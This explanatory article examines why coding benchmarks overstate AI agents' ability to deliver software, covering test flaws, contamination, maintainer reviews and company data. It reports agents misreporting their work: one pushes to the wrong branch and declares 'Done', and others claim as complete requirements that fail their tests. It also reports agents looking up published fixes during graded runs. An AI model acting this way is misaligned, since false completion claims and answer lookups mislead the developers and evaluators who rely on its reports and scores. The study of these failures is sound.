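# Why coding benchmarks do not show whether AI agents can deliver software repeatedly, and how agents mishandle failing tests

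## What does it take for a coding agent to deliver software?

A coding agent is a program that does programming work requested in ordinary language. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands in repeated steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Developers give these agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or moving a project to another framework. Researchers and AI companies measure the agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of automatically graded tasks. Writing code that runs is only part of delivering software, so how well a benchmark score reflects an agent's ability to deliver depends on what else delivery involves.

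A language model on its own can write a snippet, a short piece of code that answers a question. For example, someone asks for a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the model writes six lines. The person tries them and throws them away if they fail, and nobody else's work depends on them. Delivering a change to software involves more. Suppose an online calendar loses appointments on 29 February. The leap-year rule may be in one file, the code that stores appointments in another, and an old copy of the rule in a third. Writing the six lines may well be the easiest part of the repair. Whoever does it also has to find all of this code and make it consistent, keep the reminders and time zones working, and get the changed code into the version people use.

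### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or start a program by itself. The harness is the program around the model that lets it do these things. It controls what the model sees, which tools the model can use, and when the work continues or ends. Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* calls this layer the "agentic harness". Claude Code's tools search a project, edit files, run commands in a terminal and look things up on the web. On this definition, the same model in two harnesses makes two different agents, and one may do better work than the other.

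*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop, in which the model and harness work together, for OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message to the user and no tool call. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

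Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, so the prompt keeps growing. Each model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle at once. When the prompt nears this limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when Claude Code does this. An agent on a long job may therefore be working from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

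The loop also ends on the model's own judgement. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that, on an ordinary request, Claude stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and hands back something it "believes works". Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine rather than the closing message. Nothing in the basic loop guarantees that this message describes the changed files accurately.

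### From an edited file to a release

Developers keep a project in a repository, which holds its files and their revision history. Many use Git, a free program for tracking changes, and store a shared copy of the repository on GitHub, a hosting service. In Git, a commit is a snapshot of the project at one point in its history. Each commit has a unique identifier, so people can say exactly which version of the code they mean. A branch is a line of development, and its most recent commit is its tip. The person who repairs the calendar works on a separate branch so that the main one stays usable.

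Contributors from outside a project often work in a fork, which GitHub defines as a personal copy of another user's repository. New commits stay on a developer's machine until the developer pushes (sends) them to a remote repository. Pushing deserves some care with a coding agent. Claude Code snapshots each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems.

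A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, which means applying the changes on the first, the head branch, to the second, the base branch. The project's collaborators read the changes, comment on them and accept or reject them. Each pull request tracks one head branch in one repository, so commits pushed elsewhere do not appear in it. Unless one branch simply continues the other, merging creates a merge commit, which joins the two histories. If both branches have changed the same line in different ways, or one has edited a file that the other deleted, there is a merge conflict, which somebody has to resolve before the merge can go ahead.

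Most sizeable software projects have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. Like any other command, the one that runs the suite returns a number, called its exit status, when it finishes. GNU's *Exit Status*, part of the manual for the command interpreter Bash, gives the convention that zero means success and any other value means failure, so that different values can indicate different kinds of failure. For instance, 127 means that Bash could not find the command, so no tests ran. Finding out which test failed and why requires reading the printed output.

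Continuous integration means automatically building a project and running its tests whenever someone commits a change. A project's owners can require that these checks pass and that a reviewer approve the pull request before anyone merges it into the main branch. A release is a packaged version of the software for its users. The calendar's users don't get their appointments back until they receive a release that includes the repair.

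### What a passing test establishes

A passing test shows that particular inputs gave the expected outputs on one version of the code. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Taken literally, this is too strong, and the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes exceptions that Dijkstra himself discussed. If a function accepts only a few possible inputs, one can test them all. Tests also show whether the code works for the inputs they cover, which may be the only ones anyone cares about. And if one can prove that every input in some class behaves alike, a single test from that class is enough.

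In other cases, code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A leap-year function that accepts every fourth year passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024. It fails on 1900, a century year that was not a leap year, and a test suite that omits such years will not expose the fault. The essay's example is a function that finds an item in a list and returns the item before it. The function breaks when the item comes first, and a tester will catch this only if they think to try it.

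The essay also argues that testing has an advantage over formal proof because a test may miss a fault but does not raise a false alarm. This holds only if the expected output in the test is right, and whoever wrote it may have got it wrong or made it narrower than the task requires. Correctness is always relative to a specification, a statement of what the code should do. Code can meet its specification and still be faulty because the specification is incomplete or rests on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program writes to the same file. A request to a coding agent is often a sentence or two long, which leaves most of the specification unwritten.

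A test result applies only to the version of the code on which the test ran. If the agent makes even a small edit after the last run, it has no test result for the current version.

### A definition of repeatable delivery

The term "repeatable delivery" and the definition that follows are this reference's own and not a standard of the field. An agent delivers a change when five conditions hold:

1. The change does what the request asked for.
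2. The change breaks nothing that worked before.
3. Other people, or other agents, can maintain the resulting code: they can understand it, correct it and build on it.
4. The change reaches the branch or release that the request called for.
5. The agent reports the work truthfully, and claims nothing that its own records contradict or fail to support.

Delivery is repeatable when all five conditions hold across repeated attempts and successive changes. The agent would succeed again if it started the same task afresh, and the tenth change to a codebase would go as well as the first.

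Tests mainly check whether the change does what was requested and whether it breaks anything else. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has made the change. A regression test passes before the change and must still pass afterwards. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a well-known benchmark that grades each task with both kinds of test. Maintainability is harder to test because much of it becomes apparent only when someone next has to change the code. The pull request or released package shows whether the change was delivered, and comparing the agent's report with the record of what it did shows whether the report is true.

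Some requests require less. A throwaway script needs no maintenance, and a user who only wants an edit on their own machine doesn't need it delivered anywhere else. The definition is meant for shared software that people keep using, where a shortfall in any of the five affects other people.

Truthful reporting belongs in the list, even though it doesn't change whether the software works, because the report guides what happens next. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe that developers who delegate a task often return to a report instead of following each action, and use it to decide what to review or accept. An agent that resumes the job in a fresh session likewise depends on the notes from an earlier session, so a false claim can spoil the next change even when the current one is sound. Truthful reporting is also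 separate from the other four conditions, which concern the work itself, because an agent can fail at a task and admit it, or succeed and misdescribe what it did.

### A merge that went to the wrong branch

Case r6748 in the study by Yang and colleagues shows that an agent can complete several steps of a task without delivering the result. The case comes from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public repositories. The task concerned an existing pull request that had merge conflicts and whose head branch was in a contributor's fork. The agent merged the changes, creating a merge commit, and ran 225 "provider tests", which passed. It then pushed a branch and reported "Done".

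The push succeeded, but it created a new branch, with a prefix in its name, in the main repository. The pull request tracked the branch in the contributor's fork, so it did not change. Git rejects a push when the remote branch contains commits that the local branch lacks, but that check could not catch this mistake because the new branch did not yet exist on the remote.

The change had not reached the branch that the user needed. The agent correctly reported that the merge commit existed, the tests had passed and the push had gone through, but it was wrong to say "Done". A truthful message would have given the results of the merge and the tests, named the branch and repository that received the push, and said that the agent had not yet looked at the pull request. The delivery would still have failed, but the user would have known where to look for the problem.

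The evidence on the remaining conditions is more favourable, though incomplete. The merge seems to have been what the user wanted, because the same commit cleared the conflicts once it reached the fork. However, the agent could still have kept the wrong version of a disputed line. The 225 passing tests are evidence that the merge did not break the behaviour they exercised, but judging by their name, they covered one part of the project. Yang and colleagues do not discuss whether the merged code was maintainable, so that condition remains open. More tests of this kind would not have exposed the actual failure, because they run the project's code, which was the same whichever repository held it.

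The user found the mistake by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts. The agent checked which branch the pull request followed and pushed again under that name, but the head of the pull request did not move because the agent was still pushing to the main repository. Eventually it recognised this, added the contributor's fork as a remote, and pushed the merge commit there. This time the agent checked the pull request afterwards and found that it pointed to the new commit and was ready to merge.

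## How does a benchmark decide that an agent has succeeded?

A user discovered the misdirected merge by looking at the pull request. People who run benchmarks want to grade hundreds of tasks without anyone having to inspect the results, so they usually grade coding tasks with tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, established this approach.

### From a closed issue to a graded task

Every SWE-bench task is based on a GitHub issue, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Someone had already written a pull request that resolved the issue, and the project's maintainers had merged it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests from each pull request with and without the rest of its changes, and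 discarded any candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the repository as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change, without seeing the tests used to grade it. The grading program applies the patch to the old repository, then runs the fail-to-pass tests, which came with the maintainers' own fix, and the regression tests, which number 51 in the median task. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an old feature gets no credit. A model's score is the percentage of tasks that it resolves.

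A pass is evidence of only part of what repeatable delivery requires. The grading program does not evaluate the agent's closing message, and nobody has to merge the patch or work with the code afterwards. A pass also does not establish whether maintainers would accept the patch or whether the same agent would pass again.

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers to each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then quoted scores on this version when they released new models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the reviewers expected about 90% of the 500 tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, a web framework.

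### How one test can be wrong twice

Suppose an app for splitting restaurant bills has a rounding bug. The issue reads: "Three of us split €10.00 and the app charged us €3.33 each. The shares should add up to the bill." The maintainers fixed the function by adding the leftover cents to the shares one at a time, starting with the first person's. They also added a test that splits €10.00 three ways and expects 3.34, 3.33 and 3.33. An older regression test splits €9.00 three ways and expects three shares of €3.00.

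One agent writes a patch that adds one cent to the first share whenever the division leaves a remainder. The patch passes both tests, so the task counts as resolved. But a bill of €10.01 leaves a remainder of two cents, and the app still loses one of them. The test is too weak because it includes only one bill with a remainder.

Another agent's patch hands out every leftover cent, starting with the last person. Its shares always add up to the bill, which is all the issue required. It splits the €10.00 bill into 3.33, 3.33 and 3.34, and fails the same test. The test is too strict here because it requires an order that the issue didn't specify.

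Testing more bills would catch the bad patch but still reject the good one. A better test would check, for many bills, that the shares add up to the total and that no two differ by more than a cent. Whoever writes that test has to work out which details the issue leaves open. The maintainers had no reason to do this, because they only wanted to confirm that their own fix worked.

### OpenAI's two audits

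In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults.

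In one of the strict cases, involving a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, the maintainers' fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. A solution that does the same job under another name causes an import error before any test can run. In another case, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues at once. The benchmark description covers only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

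OpenAI chose the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, because a model kept failing them, and one would expect to find broken tasks among such problems. The figure of 59.4% therefore does not apply to the whole benchmark. The reviewers found 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of all 500. If they judged correctly, this is a minimum, since they did not examine the other 362. Selecting problems that a model failed also tends to miss tests that are too weak, because a model is likely to pass those.

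Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. They took 85 problems that none of five leading agents had solved, examined 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. That is 35%, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's sample, which was also picked for difficulty. The samples differ, but reviewers probably also disagree about how much an engineer should infer from a vague issue.

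After the first audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer, more realistic and drawn from the histories of public and private projects. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Coding agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the February figure, it is a share of the whole public set, although neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

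Some of these faults make a task too easy. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the engineers' most common choice for the main problem, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models had scored 80.3% on this public set, but no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. If both figures are right, models passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. They may have passed some because the tests were weak, and others by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement.

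OpenAI had a stake in the audit's outcome. In June 2026, its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the audited tasks are public, so a rival can check them.

### Problems that the models had already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its problems or their solutions during training. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its tasks come from public repositories, which AI companies also use as training data. OpenAI first noticed the effect when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Contamination thus makes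 the problem with strict tests worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply the unstated detail, while one that reasons well from the issue alone may fail.

To see how extensive the contamination was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered, so the experiment shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to a score.

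Jimenez and colleagues had looked for the same effect in 2023 by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both. But even the best model solved fewer than 5% of the tasks in this comparison, so there were few successes that could have come from memory.

### Stopping a crash and fixing the bug

Researchers can use security repairs to measure how much a weak test inflates a score. A security bug often comes with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash, and several benchmarks accept any patch that stops the crash. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares this check with a stricter one, using 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. For each patch, the researchers built the program, ran the crashing input ten times, and ran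 the project's existing regression tests. They then ran the tests that the project's developers had added with the real fix.

The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases and passed the developers' tests in 60.7%. Of its 101 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed the developers' tests. The existing regression tests hardly helped to distinguish the patches, since 94.6% passed them. Both figures were lower for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, which stopped 77.7% of crashes and passed the developers' tests in 43.8% of cases, and the gap between them was only slightly wider.

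A bug in the programming language PHP illustrates such a patch. PHP's function `range()`, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty array. The developers corrected the faulty check on the endpoints' types. A more defensive patch would add a check where the crash occurs and raise an error unless both endpoints are strings. This patch would stop the crash and pass the old tests, but it would fail the developers' new test because it also rejects a call with the number 9.9 and the string "0", which PHP is supposed to accept.

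This study's result applies to benchmarks that check only whether the crash still occurs. It does not justify cutting SWE-bench scores by a third, because SWE-bench already grades with the maintainers' own tests, so its passing patches have passed the harder kind of check. The developers' tests used in the study come from the same kind of source as those that OpenAI found to be too strict. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some may be too narrow, in which case some of the 33 failed patches are sound. They also ran each model only once, and they left out any bug whose fix came without a useful test, which probably favours well-kept projects.

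Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.7, and recent agents pass the crash check even more easily. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed the original checks on 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark of C and C++ security bugs. The paper questions that score because the agent may have reproduced fixes from memory and because a patch can suppress one crash without being a robust repair.

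Test conditions also strongly affected the results in the Northwestern study. With instructions for building and testing the project, the agent using Sonnet 4.0 stopped the crashes from 23 of 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 18 without them. The number of fixes that passed the developers' tests rose only from 7 to 9. In another run, an agent wrote a correct fix and extended a test file that the grading program also needed to change. The two sets of edits conflicted, and the program recorded a failure.

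In other runs, recorded under looser settings, agents found the published fix because the test environment left it accessible. This differs from contamination because the agent obtains the answer while it works. It need not involve bad intent. One agent read that its bug was an older one that had returned, and it looked up the earlier fix, as a human developer might. Its score still reflects the ability to find a fix, not to devise one. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a set of benchmarks for coding agents, needed a corrected dataset in July 2026 because newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had begun to look up the original fixes.

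### How far the scores can be trusted

Benchmarks of this kind have a reasonable defence. Tests are "cheap and objective", as Le and colleagues put it, and every system faces the same tasks. When somebody finds a fault, the benchmark's owner can correct it and recalculate the scores. A system that fails nearly every task is also unlikely to be very useful on real projects. Brand and Denain argue that scores near the top of SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own.

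Running a benchmark's tests takes little work, but making sure they are right takes much more. The first review of SWE-bench and the two later audits required more than 7,000 judgements from engineers, counting each reviewer of each task separately. The second audit still found that about 30% of the benchmark it examined was broken.

Repairing faulty tests works, at least on a small scale. *CVE-Bench*, a benchmark of security fixes, runs a hidden security test and the project's regression tests on each patch. In May 2026 a correction to the benchmark dealt with five tests that had rejected valid fixes. Each model's score rose by 3 to 7 points and the ranking stayed the same, so the faulty tests had distorted the absolute scores more than the comparison between models. Contamination is less likely to affect all models this evenly, because one model may have memorized many more solutions than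 another.

Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same harness. Brand and Denain measured 33% for the model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its maker reported 57.6% with a different harness. A gap that large between two models would look decisive.

No plausible rate of flawed tasks would lower a good agent's score from 80% to 2%, but a broken setup might, so a low score alone does not prove that an agent is weak. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code was consulting a second model before each command, and that their network settings blocked the request. Every command then waited about two minutes, and a run that exceeded its time limit would have looked like a failure of the model. In SWE-bench's first year, Jimenez and colleagues reported that Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but Claude 2 was not working as an agent. A search program chose some files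 for it, and it had to write the patch without running anything, so the score ruled out only Claude 2 used in that way.

A large gap between two agents run in the same working harness is informative, and a low score is a good reason to reject a system once somebody has checked why it failed. A lead of two or three points means little on a benchmark with dozens of faulty tasks.

### The benchmarks that companies report now

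By November 2026 the companies had mostly switched to newer benchmarks in their announcements. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reported 69.9% for its new Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and compared them on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the software company Cognition. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives only the difference between their scores: Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. The latest actual scores from OpenAI are in the September table for GPT-6 Astra, which the software company Vellum reproduced.

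| Benchmark | Model | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | GPT-6 Astra | 64.5% | OpenAI, September 2026 |

The companies reported these figures themselves, and a result in one row cannot substitute for a result in another. The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June, scored 29.3% on the version of FrontierCode then in use, which tests code against production standards. The benchmark's version also matters, because a new version may contain different tasks.

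Some newer benchmarks address the faults described above. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* averages three attempts at each task, and an attempt that would have passed scores zero if the agent broke the rules, for instance by obtaining the solution to a FrontierCode task. Scale Labs asks agents to write the tests themselves. Its grading program runs the tests on working code, then removes the code they are meant to check and runs them again. Every test must now fail, which guards against tests that pass whatever the code does. A second language model then checks the tests against a list of cases that human experts drew up. The best models score under 45% on this benchmark.

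Another remedy for contamination is to use code that no model can have seen. Specific Labs licensed private code from working businesses for its benchmark Real-SWE (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026), with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest resolution rate, at 38.8%. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, so a fault in one could change the score by up to ten points. Such a fault is also harder to find than in a public benchmark, because outsiders cannot inspect the tests.

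## Do changes that pass the tests get merged and released?

SWE-bench grades patches without asking a project's maintainers, who look after the code and may reject a patch even though it works. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, showed agents' SWE-bench patches to real maintainers. In March 2026 it reported an estimate that maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

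### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the test runner pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models running in one harness: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

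METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, and asked the maintainers to review it like any other pull request, without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. The maintainers accepted or requested changes to each of the 296 agent-written patches, and gave their main reason when they requested changes. Continuous integration could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents, since nobody had asked them to write any.

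METR's main analysis counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers refused to merge. This would understate the agents' results if the tests often rejected good patches, so METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are more common than this, but 27 issues are too few to establish how common they are.

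### Why 34% counts as 50%

Reviewers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also submitted 47 of the original human-written patches, which these projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so they must have rejected some of the agents' patches on grounds that might have led them to reject a good patch too.

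METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The test score needs no correction because all the original fixes pass the tests. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of the tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 34%. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, so the gap between tests and maintainers shrinks from 36 points to 20. Across the five real models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2.

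The correction is reasonable but imprecise. With only 47 patches, sampling error means the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that inconsistent reviewers reject the same proportion of good patches from agents as from humans.

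The maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain most of the gap. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainers rated it at least 80% of the way to something they could merge. The agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. The maintainers were somewhat strict, since they rated about 85% of the human patches at or above that 80% mark, which means more than half of the human patches they refused were near misses.

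### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality (long-winded code or code that ignores the project's conventions), for breaking other code, or for failing to do what the issue asked. The last reason is more surprising for a patch that has passed its fail-to-pass tests, but it is consistent with the weak tests described earlier.

The reasons for rejecting patches changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not resolve the issue. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the share of patches that they would merge, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more were rejected only for their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

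Some of these faults are much easier to repair than others. An agent can probably fix an awkward name or a duplicated function once a reviewer points it out, and METR thinks better instructions would prevent many such rejections. If a patch doesn't solve the problem described in the issue, someone has to notice that before it can be fixed, because the tests didn't catch it.

The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the large gap there may reflect either the project's standards or that maintainer's own.

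### Fifty minutes or eight

METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds where it crosses 50%. OpenAI's reviewers had sorted the SWE-bench tasks into time ranges, so METR used the geometric mean of each range as the task length. For example, a task of between 15 minutes and an hour counts as 30 minutes.

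Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes.

The sixfold drop and the 24-point gap come from the same reviews. If success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate drop in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way. METR also had to extend some of the curves beyond the data, because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long. It treats the direction and rough size of the difference as reliable, but the exact minutes as unstable.

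The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker still. Scores from the tests rose about 9.6 points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference is only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### First drafts and newer models

The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, and because the issues were old, a maintainer might have recognised a fix that the project had used for years.

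More importantly, each agent submitted its patch once and never saw the review, whereas a human contributor reads the comments, revises the patch and resubmits it. METR's figures therefore measure how often an agent's first draft was ready to merge, and METR says they do not establish a limit on what agents can do. But a user who accepts a patch because the tests pass is relying on that first draft.

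*SWE-Gate* (2026) evaluated four models, including the newer GPT-5.5, using tests instead of maintainers to judge the patches. Each task has ordinary functional tests and a second set that checks review constraints, which are conditions a reviewer would place on the change. The agents received these constraints along with the task. GPT-5.5 produced 227 patches that passed the functional tests, but only 160 of them also passed the second set. Across all four models, 221 of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, or 34.3%, broke a constraint.

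GPT-5.5 broke a stated constraint in about three of every ten patches that worked. That is a smaller share than the half that METR's maintainers rejected, but the two are hard to compare. An automated test can check only the constraints that someone has written as code, while a maintainer can object to anything. The agents in this test were also told the constraints, whereas METR's agents had to guess what the maintainers wanted.

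### How an agent can pass 63% of the tests and finish 8% of the work

SWE-bench gives the agent an issue that somebody has already written up, but in a company the agent may first have to find out what people want. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments, each based on a different real repository and set in a simulated engineering organisation. The agent starts with a brief handoff and has 26 simulated colleagues, each with partial knowledge. It has to question them, search the workplace records, settle contradictions between their answers and the records, and write code, which hidden tests grade. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German news report on the benchmark, the handoff averages about 200 words, and an average of six colleagues hold the decisive requirements.

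The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. According to KIberblick, GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of 101 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7.

Both figures can be true because an assignment counts as complete only if everything in it works. With ten assignments of ten tests each, an agent that passes six tests in every assignment passes 60% of the tests but completes no assignments. If it passed all ten tests in six assignments and none in the other four, it would still pass 60% of the tests, but it would also complete 60% of the assignments. The leading agents' results look much more like the first case, because they did a good part of the work in many assignments but completed very few.

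If an assignment had six separate requirements and an agent had a 63% chance of meeting each, independent of the others, it would meet all six about 6% of the time (0.63⁶ ≈ 0.06), which is the right order of magnitude. On this account, the agent has no particular weakness, and the chances of failing each requirement compound.

But another of Xuan's experiments shows that this can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving received the complete requirements at the start, their pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests each rose by about 16 percentage points. By the simple calculation, a rise from 63% to 79% would lift completed assignments from about 6% to 24%, but the share did not change. So the failures were not scattered at random. Most assignments must contain something that these agents fail at even when they know what to do, and the extra information helped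 with the other parts. Some of those obstacles could be faulty tests.

Records of the agents' work show that they missed requirements both when gathering them and when implementing them. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions on a subject to the colleague responsible for it, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents failed to ask again. They also left some requirements unfinished after learning of them, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

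The benchmark's designers control how the simulated colleagues behave, and real colleagues might volunteer information that an agent forgot to ask for. A change that meets most of its requirements may also save a developer much work. However, someone has to find out which requirements it misses, and the agent's own report does not reliably identify them.

More than half of the criteria that an attempt must meet in *sudo L7* (2026) concern something other than whether the code works. An attempt can fail because the agent did not warn of a risk or overstated one claim. As in SWE-CoWork, code that mostly works earns no credit on its own. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

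### A company that doubled its pull requests

At work, developers can read an agent's first attempt, ask the agent to fix it, or finish it by hand before asking a colleague to review it. Records from real companies therefore reflect these corrections, which the benchmarks leave out.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

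Most of these pull requests were merged. He and his colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. Because the number of pull requests doubled, the number left unmerged per developer roughly tripled. Some of those may have been quick experiments that developers didn't mind abandoning. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were merged as often as the others.

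Reverts declined slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. A revert cancels an earlier change, often because that change caused trouble. The number of reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but pull requests as a whole rose by a factor of 1.8 on the same estimate.

These results reflect well on the agents, and they don't contradict METR's. The 85% merge rate is for changes that a developer had already chosen to submit and could revise after review, whereas METR's maintainers saw patches that nobody had read beforehand.

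The merge rate also became easier to maintain because the review process changed. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically. A pull request merged in April 2026 had therefore passed a different, and probably weaker, check than one merged in early 2025.

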